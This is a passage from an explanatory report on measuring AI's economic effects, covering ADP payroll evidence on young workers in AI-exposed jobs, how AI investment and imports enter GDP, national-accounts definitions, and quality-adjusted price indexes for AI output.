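This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because high interest rates or remote work wouldn't obviously affect only the jobs whose tasks people hand over to Claude. But the classification comes from one developer's customers in 2025 and 2026, after much of the decline had happened. Occupations with many routine, well-documented tasks may be easy to automate and may also have been losing entry-level jobs for other reasons.

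The paper offers a related explanation, that AI is better at replacing codified knowledge, found in textbooks and manuals, than tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. Young workers have mostly codified knowledge. The researchers had a language model score each job title on both kinds, and entry-level employment grew more slowly in jobs where codified knowledge mattered most. This relationship is no longer statistically significant after accounting for the share of workers with degrees.

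### The monthly readings

ADP chief economist Richardson reported in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower in July 2026 than a year earlier, the 34th consecutive month of year-over-year decline. Employment of the same age group in the least exposed jobs was flat.

In July, employment in highly exposed jobs was 0.1% higher than a year earlier for workers of all ages. In June, it had been 0.2% lower, according to Richardson. A slightly different set of firms could easily produce a difference of 0.3 percentage points, even though the sign changed.

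In the dashboard's data, 43.8% of women aged 22 to 25 work in the occupations most exposed to AI, compared with 32.4% of men that age. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab attributes most of the difference between young women's and young men's AI-related employment trends to this gap, rather than to worse treatment of women within the same jobs.

### Controlling for what happens to each firm

Young workers in exposed jobs may be concentrated in companies that were cutting back anyway. To allow for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the following model separately for each age group:

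log E[workers(f, q, t)] = α(f, q) + β(f, t) + γ(q, t)

Here *f* is a firm, *q* is one of the five exposure groups and *t* is a month. The term α accounts for each firm's usual mix of jobs, and β accounts for anything that affects all of a firm's jobs equally in a given month. If a bank cuts every kind of job by 10%, β captures the whole cut. The term γ measures how much further employment fell in exposed jobs than in the least exposed jobs at the same firm.

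With the current data and few restrictions on which firms to include, the decline by June 2026 was 6.8 log points in the most exposed fifth and 11.3 in the next fifth. (For changes this small, log points are close to percentages.) Both declines are statistically significant, but it is odd that the most exposed jobs fell less.

The estimate for the most exposed fifth is also fragile. Since 2025, the economists have improved how they match occupations to exposure scores and filled in missing job titles. When they apply the original version's stricter rules for choosing firms to the new data, the estimate is less than half its original size and no longer significant (p = 0.26). The estimate for the next fifth is about as large as before.

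The authors disclose all this and say they now lead with the simple comparison because it requires no modeling choices. That makes the headline figure easier to reproduce, but the 19% also includes whatever happened to particular firms for reasons unrelated to AI. In an earlier update, from February 2026, they found that with the fullest controls the declines became statistically significant only in 2024. The dashboard's notes attribute the earlier declines mostly to other causes.

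### Rival explanations

The simplest objection is that the decline in exposed jobs began before ChatGPT. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank and others, 2026) argues this, and Iscenko and Curto Millet also found that exposed and less exposed jobs were already on different paths. The ADP data partly support this. Relative to the least exposed jobs, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 percentage points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points.

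Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that about 13 of the 30 points had fully reversed the pandemic boom by November 2022, and that the other 17 came afterward. If employment were only returning to normal, it should have stopped falling when it got there. This is a good answer to the claim that the decline only reversed a temporary boom, but it doesn't rule out some other lasting change that began in the same years.

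The authors tested several candidates by adding controls to a comparison between occupations. The table gives the percentage-point change from November 2022 to June 2026 in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth.

| Controls | Firms at ADP since 2018 | Firms at ADP since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
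| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 (weakly significant) | −5.9 (not significant) |
| All three | −8.0 (not significant) | −5.1 (not significant) |

**Interest rates.** The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to rates makes almost no difference to the gap, which kept widening after rates peaked. But the sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may understate how much the 2022 increases hurt technology companies and other employers of office workers. A more convincing test excludes technology firms or computer occupations, and the pattern remains.

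**Remote work.** Many exposed jobs can be done from home, and managers may be reluctant to hire beginners whom they would have to train remotely. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work explained the fall in the junior share of new hires in exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same regression on ADP data and got the opposite result. Adding remote work to the regression strengthened the 2025 association with AI exposure from −1.06 to −1.52 percentage points per standard deviation.

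Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings, and relied on the data company Revelio Labs' classification of junior roles. The Stanford team used payroll records and classified workers by age. A 35-year-old who changes careers and starts at the bottom is therefore junior by role but not by age. Applying both definitions to the same data would show how much of the disagreement comes from the definitions and how much from the people each source covers.

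Education is the hardest objection to answer, because controlling for it cuts the estimate by at least half. The pandemic disrupted schooling, and the market for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI replaces knowledge that universities teach, controlling for degrees removes part of AI's own effect. The two explanations are hard to separate in the data because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has a workforce with more than 35% graduates. Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, however, employment of young workers still fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, which favors an AI explanation.

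Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would be a more direct test, but ADP anonymizes its clients, so the Stanford team can't tell which ones use it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) cites two studies based on other data, and their results conflict. An American study of résumés and job postings found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI relative to firms that did not. A Danish study found the same age pattern as in the ADP data, but no link between that pattern and whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI.

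SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar declines in hiring of AI-exposed young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. These findings make it unlikely that the pattern is an accident of ADP's data, but they don't identify its cause. A decline that began in 2022 is rather early to attribute to ChatGPT, which was released on November 30 of that year.

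### How typical ADP's clients are

The ADP clients in the study's sample are larger than the average American firm, and few have under ten employees. The sample overrepresents manufacturing and wholesale and underrepresents shops, hotels and restaurants.

The best check on ADP's payroll data is the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau. In the ADP sample, young workers' employment between 2022 and 2024 grew 13.2 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. In the Census survey, the gap was only 2.2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. Limiting the survey data to full-time employees hardly changes the result.

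The difference varies greatly by sector:

| Sector | Gap in ADP data | Gap in Census survey |
|---|---|---|
| Professional services, information and finance | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points |
| All sectors | −13.2 points | −1.9 to −2.2 points |

The ADP data and the Census survey agree closely in white-collar industries, which strongly supports the finding there. But these industries employ 34% of the young workers in the ADP sample and about 22% of those in the Census survey. The ADP sample underrepresents education, health and public administration, where the Census survey shows growth in exposed jobs.

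Problems with the survey may explain part of the discrepancy. The Census Bureau changed its population estimates for 2024 and advises against comparing totals across years. Counting respondents without weights roughly doubles the survey's gap, to between 4 and 5 points, but that is still only about a third of the gap in ADP's data. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) acknowledges that the results may not generalize to the broader economy. The 19% is best read as describing a group of established, mostly larger firms, and some of the missing jobs may have moved to employers outside the sample.

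### Job postings and online profiles

Other companies build labor data from what employers and workers put online.

| Source | Raw material | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcast | Job advertisements from many websites | Demand by occupation, employer and skill |
| Indeed | Job advertisements on its own site | Changes in demand from day to day |
| Revelio Labs | Public professional profiles, along with job postings | Hiring, departures and career moves |
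| LinkedIn | Its members' own profiles | Hiring, and moves between jobs and industries |

Lightcast's software collects job advertisements, removes duplicates and works out the occupation and required skills from the text. Postings can reveal a change in an employer's hiring plans before anyone is hired, which payroll records can't. But they are an imperfect count of jobs, because an employer may leave a posting up after filling the position, use one to hire ten people, or advertise with no serious intention of hiring. Jobs filled through personal contacts may never be advertised.

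AI can make these problems worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Wiles and Horton in which generative AI led employers to post more jobs that they had less intention of filling. In that case, AI could reduce hiring while the number of postings rose.

Profiles have the advantage of following people from one employer to the next. Revelio uses models to infer occupation and seniority from each job title, then weights the results to compensate for people without profiles. Coverage is best for office workers and worst for cleaners, warehouse staff and others in jobs with little exposure to AI. Studies of AI exposure need both groups, so their data may be less reliable for the low-exposure comparison group.

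People also update their profiles late, especially after losing a job. Suppose 100,000 people start new jobs each month and half of them update their profiles promptly. The data company sees 50,000 new jobs and doubles that number to estimate the total. If only 45% update promptly the next month, the company sees 45,000, doubles it again, and reports a 10% fall to 90,000 hires, even though hiring hasn't changed. Later updates will correct the error, but by then the first figure may have been in the news for weeks.

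The 2025 government shutdown tested how well private data could substitute for official figures. According to the Richmond Fed's *Public and Private Labor Market Data*, employment estimates from two private sources differed by 100,000 jobs during the shutdown. Without an official figure, nobody could tell which estimate was more accurate. ADP, Revelio and the payroll company Gusto each define employment differently.

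### ADP's monthly report and the official one

ADP also publishes a national estimate of private employment, separate from the Canaries Dashboard and based on a wider set of clients. On December 2, 2026, ADP estimated that private employers had added 76,000 jobs in November, close to the 80,000 that economists had expected (Kazin, 2026, *Private sector added 76,000 jobs in November, below expectations, ADP says*). Two days later, the BLS put the figure at 6,000.

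A gap like this isn't very unusual. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, compared monthly changes in the ADP and official series since April 2010 and found that ADP's figures accounted for 58% of the variation in the official ones. Its formula for predicting the official change, in thousands of jobs, is 1.459 times ADP's figure minus 67. For November, the formula gives about 44,000, which is closer than ADP's figure to the official 6,000 but still 38,000 too high.

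The official figure is also provisional. Econbrowser's *The Employment Release and Business Cycle Indicators* (2026) notes that in 2025 the total for all employers changed by an average of 53,000 between the first and third releases. It recommends looking at the trend, and both series show private job growth slowing.

ADP's employment report can't fully replace the official one because it depends on government data. Once a year, ADP Research adjusts its estimates to match the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, as BLS does with its own payroll survey. Between adjustments, ADP has to estimate what the next census will show. If the government stopped publishing the census, ADP's national figures could drift from the true level without anyone knowing.

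### Access and permanence

ADP's figure for total employment comes out only two days before the official report, although ADP has also introduced a more frequent reading, which Richardson calls a labor-market pulse in *Meeting the moment*. The bigger advantage is detail, because ADP has enough payroll records to track a group as narrow as young customer service representatives from month to month.

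Outsiders have to trust work that they can't fully repeat, because ADP's individual payroll records are confidential. The Stanford team publishes its results by occupation and offers its code on request, but critics can't rerun the analysis with a different set of firms, and the choice of firms has already changed one of the main estimates. ADP helps fund the Stanford lab and may review papers to prevent the release of confidential information. Nothing in the study suggests that the company has influenced the findings.

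Private records can also change without notice, because companies keep them to run their businesses, not to produce statistics. In September and October 2025, the share of workers with no job title in ADP's records suddenly rose, and the researchers had to fill in the gaps from earlier and later months. A company can stop sharing its data, too. ADP used to give the Federal Reserve some of its payroll data for a more immediate view of the economy but, according to Pew Research Center, no longer does.

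## How AI investment enters GDP

By the fall of 2026, US companies were investing about $840 billion a year in data centers, computers and communications equipment, or about 2.5% of GDP, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026). This spending is much easier to find in official data than any effect on jobs. But it adds far less to GDP than its size suggests, because most of the equipment is imported. The national accounts, the statistics used to calculate GDP, have no line for AI, so economists have to infer its contribution from broader categories. Two careful estimates for the same quarter can differ by a factor of about two.

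### The expenditure identity

BEA's main method of calculating GDP is to add up spending on final goods and services:

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

GDP is the sum of consumer spending (C), private investment (I), government spending (G) and exports (X), minus imports (M). AI can appear in any of these. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) gives some examples. A person who pays for ChatGPT adds to C, and a government department that runs its models on Microsoft's cloud adds to G. A foreign company that uses a Google data center in the United States adds to X.

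The formula subtracts imports because the other terms already include them. Suppose a company buys $100 of servers, of which $70 is imported. Investment rises by $100 and imports rise by $70, so GDP rises by $30, the part that people and firms in the United States produced. The imports don't reduce GDP; if the whole $100 had come from abroad, GDP would not have changed.

How much AI investment adds to GDP depends heavily on the import share, which economists measure in different ways. The Federal Reserve's *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account, Accessible Data* (2026) puts the share for high-tech equipment at almost 100% in 2025, or about 60% after subtracting exports. Buying $100 of servers would add $40 to GDP if the share were 60%, and nothing if it were 100%.

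Some of the value in an imported server is American. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but factories in Asia make them, and the finished server may arrive from Mexico. The accounts should record Nvidia's income from this foreign production as an export of services. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that the accounts may miss some of this income, which would make measured GDP too low.

### One data center, item by item

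*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the cost of a typical 200-megawatt campus for training AI at about $8.2 billion. About two-thirds of that is computing equipment, and the rest is real estate and power. The table shows where the main costs of such a campus, and of the software and models that run on it, enter the national accounts.

| Item | Where it enters GDP | Complication |
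|---|---|---|
| Land | Nowhere, apart from fees | Nobody produced it, so a sale only changes its owner |
| Building | Investment in structures | Counted as the builders do the work |
| Servers | Investment in computers and peripheral equipment | The category includes ordinary office computers |
| Network switches | Investment in communications equipment | The category includes mobile phone and broadcasting equipment |
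| Power equipment | Investment in equipment or power structures | Factories and utilities buy it too |
| Purchased software | Investment in intellectual property | Only if the buyer will use it for more than a year |
| Software written in-house | Investment in intellectual property | Nobody sells it, so BEA values it at cost |
| Model training | Investment in research and development (R&D) | Only if the developer records the cost as R&D |
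| Electricity to run the servers | Not counted separately | It is used up in producing computing services |

Furman estimates that imports make up about 90% of spending on computers and 10% of spending on construction. If the 90% share applied to the equipment and the 10% share to everything else on the campus, the $8.2 billion would add about $3 billion to GDP over the construction period. That is probably too high, since some of the power and cooling equipment would also be imported.

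Model training is the least certain item. If a developer rents $1 billion of computing power to train a model and reports the cost as R&D, investment rises by $1 billion. If it reports the payment as a running cost instead, final spending doesn't change.

The servers also counted as investment when the cloud company bought them. This is correct because GDP is a *gross* measure, which doesn't subtract the wear on equipment. But it favors an industry whose chips go out of date within a few years. Carpinelli and colleagues expect AI to add much less to net income than to GDP, because net income subtracts the cost of replacing those chips.

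### When a business buys AI services

Most business spending on AI goes to *intermediate inputs*, which are goods and services used up in producing others. GDP doesn't count these inputs separately, because their cost is already in the price of the final product. Instead, GDP is the sum of value added across the country, where a company's value added is its sales minus its purchased inputs. If a law firm sells $1,000 of advice to households and buys nothing from other companies, its value added is $1,000. If it then starts paying $50 for AI and its sales don't change, its value added falls to $950. The other $50 is value added by the AI provider and its suppliers, so GDP is unchanged if the AI is produced entirely within the country.

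| Case | Law firm's value added | US AI company's value added | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the firm buys AI | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| It pays $50 for AI and sells the same amount | $950 | $50 | $1,000 |
| It pays $50 for AI and sells $1,080 | $1,030 | $50 | $1,080 |
| It pays $50 to a foreign AI company and sells the same amount | $950 | $0 | $950 |

In the second case, the firm might have paid for the AI by cutting $50 of wages. The AI company gains a customer and someone loses income, but GDP doesn't change. AI developers' sales to businesses could therefore grow many times over with no direct effect on GDP. GDP would rise only if the buyers produced more, or if the people they no longer needed produced something elsewhere.

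Industry statistics give a better view of these sales. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that AI developers already account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's gross output, a measure that includes sales to other businesses. Carpinelli and colleagues also summed the value added in computer manufacturing, data processing and computer systems design. These industries contributed about 0.5 percentage points to annualized GDP growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, around 40% of growth in that half-year. However, much of their work is unrelated to AI.

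The same paper predicts that AI services could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment behind them. A rack of Nvidia's servers costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building, and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year at list prices. A fully used data center would therefore earn back its cost within a year. The paper also assumes, on weaker grounds, that final users buy a large share of these services, because few other businesses had adopted AI when it came out in January 2026. No data exist on the split between final users and businesses, and the share of US businesses using AI has since risen from about 19% to 25%.

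### Three estimates of AI's contribution

| Estimate | Spending included | Baseline | Treatment of imports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve staff, July 2026 | Software, computers, data center buildings, power facilities | None; all growth counts | Subtracts part of net computer imports | 0.73 of 2.1 points of growth in the first quarter of 2026 |
| Carpinelli and colleagues, January 2026 | Software, computers and other information equipment | None; all growth counts | Subtracts technology imports | Just under 0.3, then 0.6 and 0.2 points in the first three quarters of 2025 |
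| Furman, November 2026 | Computers, communications equipment, data center buildings | Trend from 2015 to 2022 | Assumes 75% is imported | GDP 0.3% higher by the third quarter of 2026 |

The first estimate comes from Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. They calculate how much each category contributed to GDP growth, which is approximately:

Contribution = category's share of GDP × its growth in the quarter × 4

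Multiplying by 4 converts quarterly growth to an annual rate. A category that makes up 1% of GDP and grows by 15% in a quarter contributes about 0.6 percentage points to annualized GDP growth.

For the first quarter of 2026, the Federal Reserve's data file for the note gives contributions of 0.59 points from computers, 0.53 from software, and 0.03 each from data center buildings and power facilities. These add up to 1.18 points. Net imports of computers and parts subtract 0.45, leaving 0.73.

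Software therefore accounts for most of the result, while computers add only 0.14 points net of imports. Much of that software spending would have happened without AI. In 2022, before the boom in AI investment, the same calculation gives an average of 0.34 points a quarter. Subtracting that as a rough baseline would cut the 2026 figure to about 0.4. Soto and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of categories is a strong assumption. Researchers at the St. Louis Fed also include R&D (Wells, 2026, *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*), another large category with plenty of non-AI spending.

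The Federal Reserve calculation can be compared directly with the one by Carpinelli and colleagues for three quarters. The figures are percentage points of annualized growth.

| Quarter | Soto and colleagues, before imports | Soto and colleagues, after imports | Carpinelli and colleagues, after imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | 0.99 | 0.50 | Just under 0.3 |
| 2025, second | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.6 |
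| 2025, third | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.2 |
| 2025, fourth | 0.75 | 0.14 | – |
| 2026, first | 1.18 | 0.73 | – |

Two choices explain much of the gap. Carpinelli and colleagues include other kinds of information equipment, and investment in these fell in the second and third quarters of 2025. Soto and colleagues subtract only part of the trade in computers, because households buy some of the imports. They set that part equal to capital goods' share of all trade in capital and consumer goods. If that share were 60%, subtracting all the trade in computers would increase the drag in early 2026 from 0.45 to 0.75 points and reduce the contribution from 0.73 to 0.43. The share probably suits servers badly, because it is based on trade in all kinds of goods and households don't buy servers.

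Timing adds to the quarterly swings. Suppose $10 billion of imported servers arrive in December and a company installs them in January. The accounts subtract the servers as imports and add them to inventories, so GDP doesn't fall in December. But an estimate of AI's contribution that leaves out inventories would show a drag in the fourth quarter and a boost in the first. This could explain part of the rise from 0.14 to 0.73 and is a good reason to average several quarters.

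Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* suggests that AI may be playing a bigger role in the economy than these figures imply. That is true of demand, since companies did spend the money, but not of US production, which is what GDP measures.

Estimates that leave out imports can greatly overstate technology's contribution to GDP growth. In September 2025, Furman calculated that without information processing equipment and software, GDP would have grown at an annual rate of just 0.1% in the first half of that year (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). The calculation removed the investment but not the imports that went with it. When Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted technology imports, technology's contribution to first-quarter growth fell from more than one percentage point to just under 0.3. Over the next two quarters, consumer spending contributed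 1.7 and 2.4 points, far more than technology.

### What would have happened without the boom

AI investment's contribution to GDP growth differs from the amount of growth that would disappear without AI. If data centers had not hired so many electricians, other builders might have hired them. To try to account for this, Furman (2026) compared simulations with and without the AI investment boom, using FRB/US, a model of the US economy that the Federal Reserve uses for forecasting.

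The simulation counts only spending above the 2015–2022 trend. This excess reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, about half of all spending in these categories. Because 75% of it is imported, it directly adds about 0.3% to GDP. The model then adds the boom's effects on the rest of the economy, including higher interest rates, which discourage other investment such as housing. The final effect is still about 0.3%. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend, brings it to 0.6%.

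Epoch AI, a research group, uses the same trend to estimate AI's share of computer spending. It found that the growth in this spending since mid-2023 closely matched both imports of AI chips and Nvidia's sales to US customers, which supports the method. But the method relies on the trend to estimate what companies would have spent without AI, and that becomes harder to guess every year. If companies are buying fewer ordinary computers to pay for AI, the method understates AI's share.

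Furman's 0.3% is a change in the level of GDP over more than two years, so it can't be compared directly with a quarterly contribution of 0.73 points. Adding up the Federal Reserve's quarterly contributions from mid-2024 to early 2026 and dividing by four gives a comparable figure of about 0.8% of GDP, or 0.3% without software. The close match with Furman is partly luck, since the two methods use different baselines and end dates. Still, whether software counts as AI seems to affect the estimate more than the choice between simple accounting and a large economic model.

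None of the three estimates includes productivity gains from using AI. Furman sees possible signs of such gains but calls them debatable and not large.

### BEA's research on AI

BEA has studied what it would take to measure AI production directly. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) points out that BEA's product tables have thousands of categories, including three for types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking, but none only for AI. The tables combine AI production with other chips, software, computer services and R&D.

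Highfill and colleagues looked for data that measure AI separately. Trade statistics have dozens of semiconductor categories, but all of them combine AI chips with others. Private firms sell estimates of AI revenue, which BEA may not be able to afford. A federal survey of business R&D first asked about AI in 2019, and 2,590 companies reported spending on it, but the survey hasn't asked consistently since. New government data would take many years to collect, so any official series in the near future, such as a satellite account, would rely on outside sources. *Measuring the AI economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) already presents a measure built outside government, called "AI GDP."

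BEA has also looked for AI's effects in the data it already has. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels 2026) ranks industries by the share of businesses using AI and compares the top quarter with the rest. It tests whether the gap between them on 38 measures of output, productivity, inputs and labor changed after 2021. In the main model, AI was associated with higher productivity, lower use of inputs and a shift toward younger, less educated workers. The results were weaker when the paper assumed a different date for AI becoming widespread, although AI then appeared to save labor.

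These results are too fragile to show what AI did. The main model has only two years of data after the change, 2022 and 2023, when industries were also recovering from the pandemic at different speeds. With 38 outcomes, a test at the usual 5% level would find about two significant effects by chance. The shift toward younger workers is also hard to reconcile with the ADP payroll data, in which young people's employment fell in the jobs most exposed to AI. The two studies cover different years, and one compares industries while the other compares occupations.

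The accounts behind this work also lag. BEA and BLS added 2024 to their joint industry-level production account in April 2026, almost 16 months after the year ended.

### From first estimate to comprehensive revision

Every estimate of AI's contribution uses GDP figures that BEA will later revise. For the first, or *advance*, estimate, BEA has to project some data, such as construction spending for the quarter's final month. The second and third estimates use fuller surveys, including those of service companies.

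BEA's estimate of annualized GDP growth for the second quarter of 2025 rose from 3.0% on July 30 to 3.3% on August 28 and 3.8% on September 25, when BEA published the third estimate together with its annual revision. The total revision of 0.8 percentage points was larger than the 0.6 points that Carpinelli and colleagues attribute to technology investment in that quarter.

The government shutdown delayed BEA's first estimate for the next quarter until December 23, 84 days after the quarter ended.

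BEA can also change its definitions in the comprehensive revisions it makes every five years, most recently in September 2023. It began to treat software as investment in 1999 and R&D in 2013. Before those changes, a company that wrote its own software or trained its own model would have added nothing to measured investment. BEA recalculates earlier years when it changes a definition, so the GDP series doesn't have a break like the one that new wording caused in the Census Bureau's AI survey.

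### The 2025 System of National Accounts

The next large change to the definitions will come from the System of National Accounts (SNA), the international rulebook for GDP. The United States still follows the 2008 edition. The 2025 edition treats AI systems as a type of computer software and encourages countries to report them separately. That would give AI its own line within software investment, although servers and data centers would stay in their existing categories.

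The 2025 edition also counts data as an investment when an organization produces it for its own use. When a retailer builds a database of its customers' purchases, the accounts currently treat the cost as an ordinary expense. Under the new rules, the database will be an asset if the retailer uses it for more than a year.

In *Toward Economics Statistics On*, a BEA working paper, Santiago Calderón (2026) recalculates past GDP with data counted as investment. The paper finds $875 billion of investment in data in 2024. Including it raises average GDP growth from 2002 to 2024 by 0.07 percentage points a year, from 2.14% to 2.21%. The increase comes from counting more of what the economy already produced.

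The effect on AI developers may be small. The new category excludes data produced for R&D because the R&D figures already include their cost. Data that a company gathers to train a model may therefore still count as R&D. The United Nations has set 2029–2030 as the target for countries to adopt the new edition, and BEA is still testing its methods.

Those methods could struggle if AI starts to do the work. Because companies don't sell this data, BEA would estimate its value from the cost of producing it, starting with wages:

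Investment in data = α × total of (workers × average wage × share of time spent creating data)

The total covers every occupation that helps to create data, and α adds other costs, such as computers and electricity. Suppose a company has 100 database administrators who earn $100,000 each and spend 60% of their time on this work. If α is 2, its investment is $12 million. If AI then lets 50 people maintain the same database, the estimate falls to $6 million, even though the company has the same asset. α would rise as computing costs replaced wages, but slowly, because BEA bases it on a ten-year average. BEA values software written in-house in a similar way, and AI agents already do that work.

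## Prices, quality change and productivity

Investment figures record how many dollars companies spend on AI. To measure real growth, statisticians also need to know how much each dollar bought, which is difficult when a product improves as fast as AI does. If they underestimate the improvement, they underestimate output. Price errors also distort productivity statistics, where economists expect AI's broadest effects to appear eventually.

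### How a deflator works

A *deflator* is a price index that converts spending in dollars into a quantity of real output:

Real output = spending ÷ price index × 100

If spending on haircuts rises by 10% only because haircuts cost 10% more, real output stays the same. Real output is harder to measure for AI, because the service can change while its listed price stays the same. Suppose customers spend $100 million on a chatbot in each of two years, and the second year's version does twice as much for the same subscription. A price index would show no change unless it included a *quality adjustment*, which corrects for the improvement.

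| | Price index, year 1 | Price index, year 2 | Real output, year 1 | Real output, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quality adjustment | 100 | 100 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Full quality adjustment | 100 | 50 | $100 million | $200 million |

The effect on GDP depends on who the customers are. If they are households, leaving out the adjustment understates real GDP growth. If they are law firms, the chatbot is an intermediate input. The adjustment then adds $100 million to the AI company's real output and the same amount to the law firms' real purchases, so GDP doesn't change. A poor deflator for business AI therefore mainly credits productivity gains to the wrong industry. If the law firms then give better advice, statisticians would need a good deflator for legal advice to measure the improvement.

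### How agencies deflate software and cloud services

BLS tracks monthly prices for a sample of products for its Producer Price Index. According to BLS's *Quality Adjustment in the Producer Price Index*, the index must exclude any price change that comes from a change in the product or in how companies sell it.

For cloud computing, BLS has developed a *hedonic* method, which uses a regression to estimate how much each feature of a product adds to its price. Suppose a new cloud server rents for $1.10 an hour and an older one for $1.00, but the new one has more memory, which the regression estimates adds 20% to the price. The quality-adjusted price has fallen by about 8%, since 1.10 ÷ 1.20 is about 0.92. BLS tried this on 2017 to 2019 data for servers from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Listed prices were flat, and the quality-adjusted change came from new products entering the market and old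 ones leaving.

That method suits rented hardware, but it would miss much of the progress in AI. A developer can put a better model on the same server, which improves the answers without changing the server's processors or memory.

BEA's software deflators, which rely largely on packaged software prices and programmers' wages, with an adjustment for productivity, have barely moved during the AI boom. *Price Index for Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*, in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, shows that packaged software prices were unchanged in 2023 and rose 2.3% in 2024. Custom software prices fell 0.7% in 2024, according to FRED. Much of the software in these categories has nothing to do with AI, so the figures could be roughly right. But software companies were also adding AI features to existing products, often without raising the price, which should have lowered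 a quality-adjusted index.

Official statisticians have been slow to account for new products before. Korinek and McKelvey cite a 1999 study by the economist Hausman, which found that leaving out mobile phones caused official statistics to overstate the rise in telephone prices by about 2.3 percentage points a year.

### From electricity to AI output

In *Measuring the AI economy*, Korinek and McKelvey estimate how much AI the United States produces and how quickly its quality-adjusted price is falling. They begin with electricity because companies don't publish most of the figures needed for these estimates.

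One estimate of the value of AI computing starts with projections of the electricity that AI data centers use. Dividing that electricity by the power each type of chip draws gives the number of hours the chips run. Multiplying those hours by the hourly rent for each type of chip gives the value of the computing. For example, if a data center uses 1.4 million kilowatt-hours in a month and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, the chips run for a million hours. At $2 an hour, that is $2 million of computing.

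By this method, US spending on AI computing was $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Computing power grew faster than spending, more than tripling each year, because newer chips do more work per dollar. A separate estimate based on worldwide chip sales is broadly similar after allowing for its wider coverage.

Korinek and McKelvey assume that half of this computing goes to *inference* (running finished models for users) and half to training and research. They deflate each half differently.

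For inference, Korinek and McKelvey use prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models. The data show the cheapest model each week at each level of benchmark performance. They track the price at each level from month to month and combine the changes into one index. A new top level enters the index only in the month after it appears, so an expensive new model doesn't look like a price increase.

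At a fixed level of performance, the price of a token fell by about 97% a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens. But models also used about 2.2 times as many tokens per answer each year. The rest is arithmetic:

- 35 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 16, so a dollar bought about 16 times as much inference as a year earlier.
- Spending on inference grew about 2.4-fold, which brings the growth in volume to about 39-fold a year, using unrounded figures.

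For training, they use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given performance by about two-thirds a year. Each unit of computing therefore achieves nearly three times as much. Since computing power also more than tripled, training output grew almost ninefold a year. Combining inference and training, AI production grew about 24-fold in each of 2024 and 2025. Better algorithms contributed more than new data centers or better chips, according to Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*

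### AI GDP

Korinek and McKelvey then ask what AI would contribute if all the data centers and AI laboratories were on an island with its own GDP. The island sells AI services to people elsewhere and invests in new models. It imports electricity and human labor. It also imports chips, but these count as investment too, so they cancel out of the island's GDP.

| Component, 2025 | Billions of dollars |
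|---|---|
| Training and research computing | 109.6 |
| Revenue from AI services | 164.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labor for AI services | −11.0 |
| Data center labor | −0.4 |
| Nominal AI GDP | 250.7 |

The total of about $250 billion, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines, depends almost entirely on the estimate of computing spending. Korinek and McKelvey set service revenue at 1.5 times the cost of inference and service labor at 10% of it, so AI GDP comes to about 1.14 times computing spending every year. If AI companies became much more profitable, this measure would not show it.

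After quality adjustment, AI GDP grew by about 2,600% a year and reached $31 trillion in 2025, in 2023 prices. That is about the size of the US economy, which is a good reason not to treat the figure as a measure of value. Customers bought so much AI in 2025 because it had become cheap, and nobody would have paid 2023 prices for all of it.

Korinek and McKelvey calculate that real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if every improvement in AI had passed directly into final output. They treat this as an upper bound and don't claim that official growth figures are wrong by that much. The true effect is probably far smaller, because businesses buy much of this AI as an intermediate input.

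### The weakest assumptions

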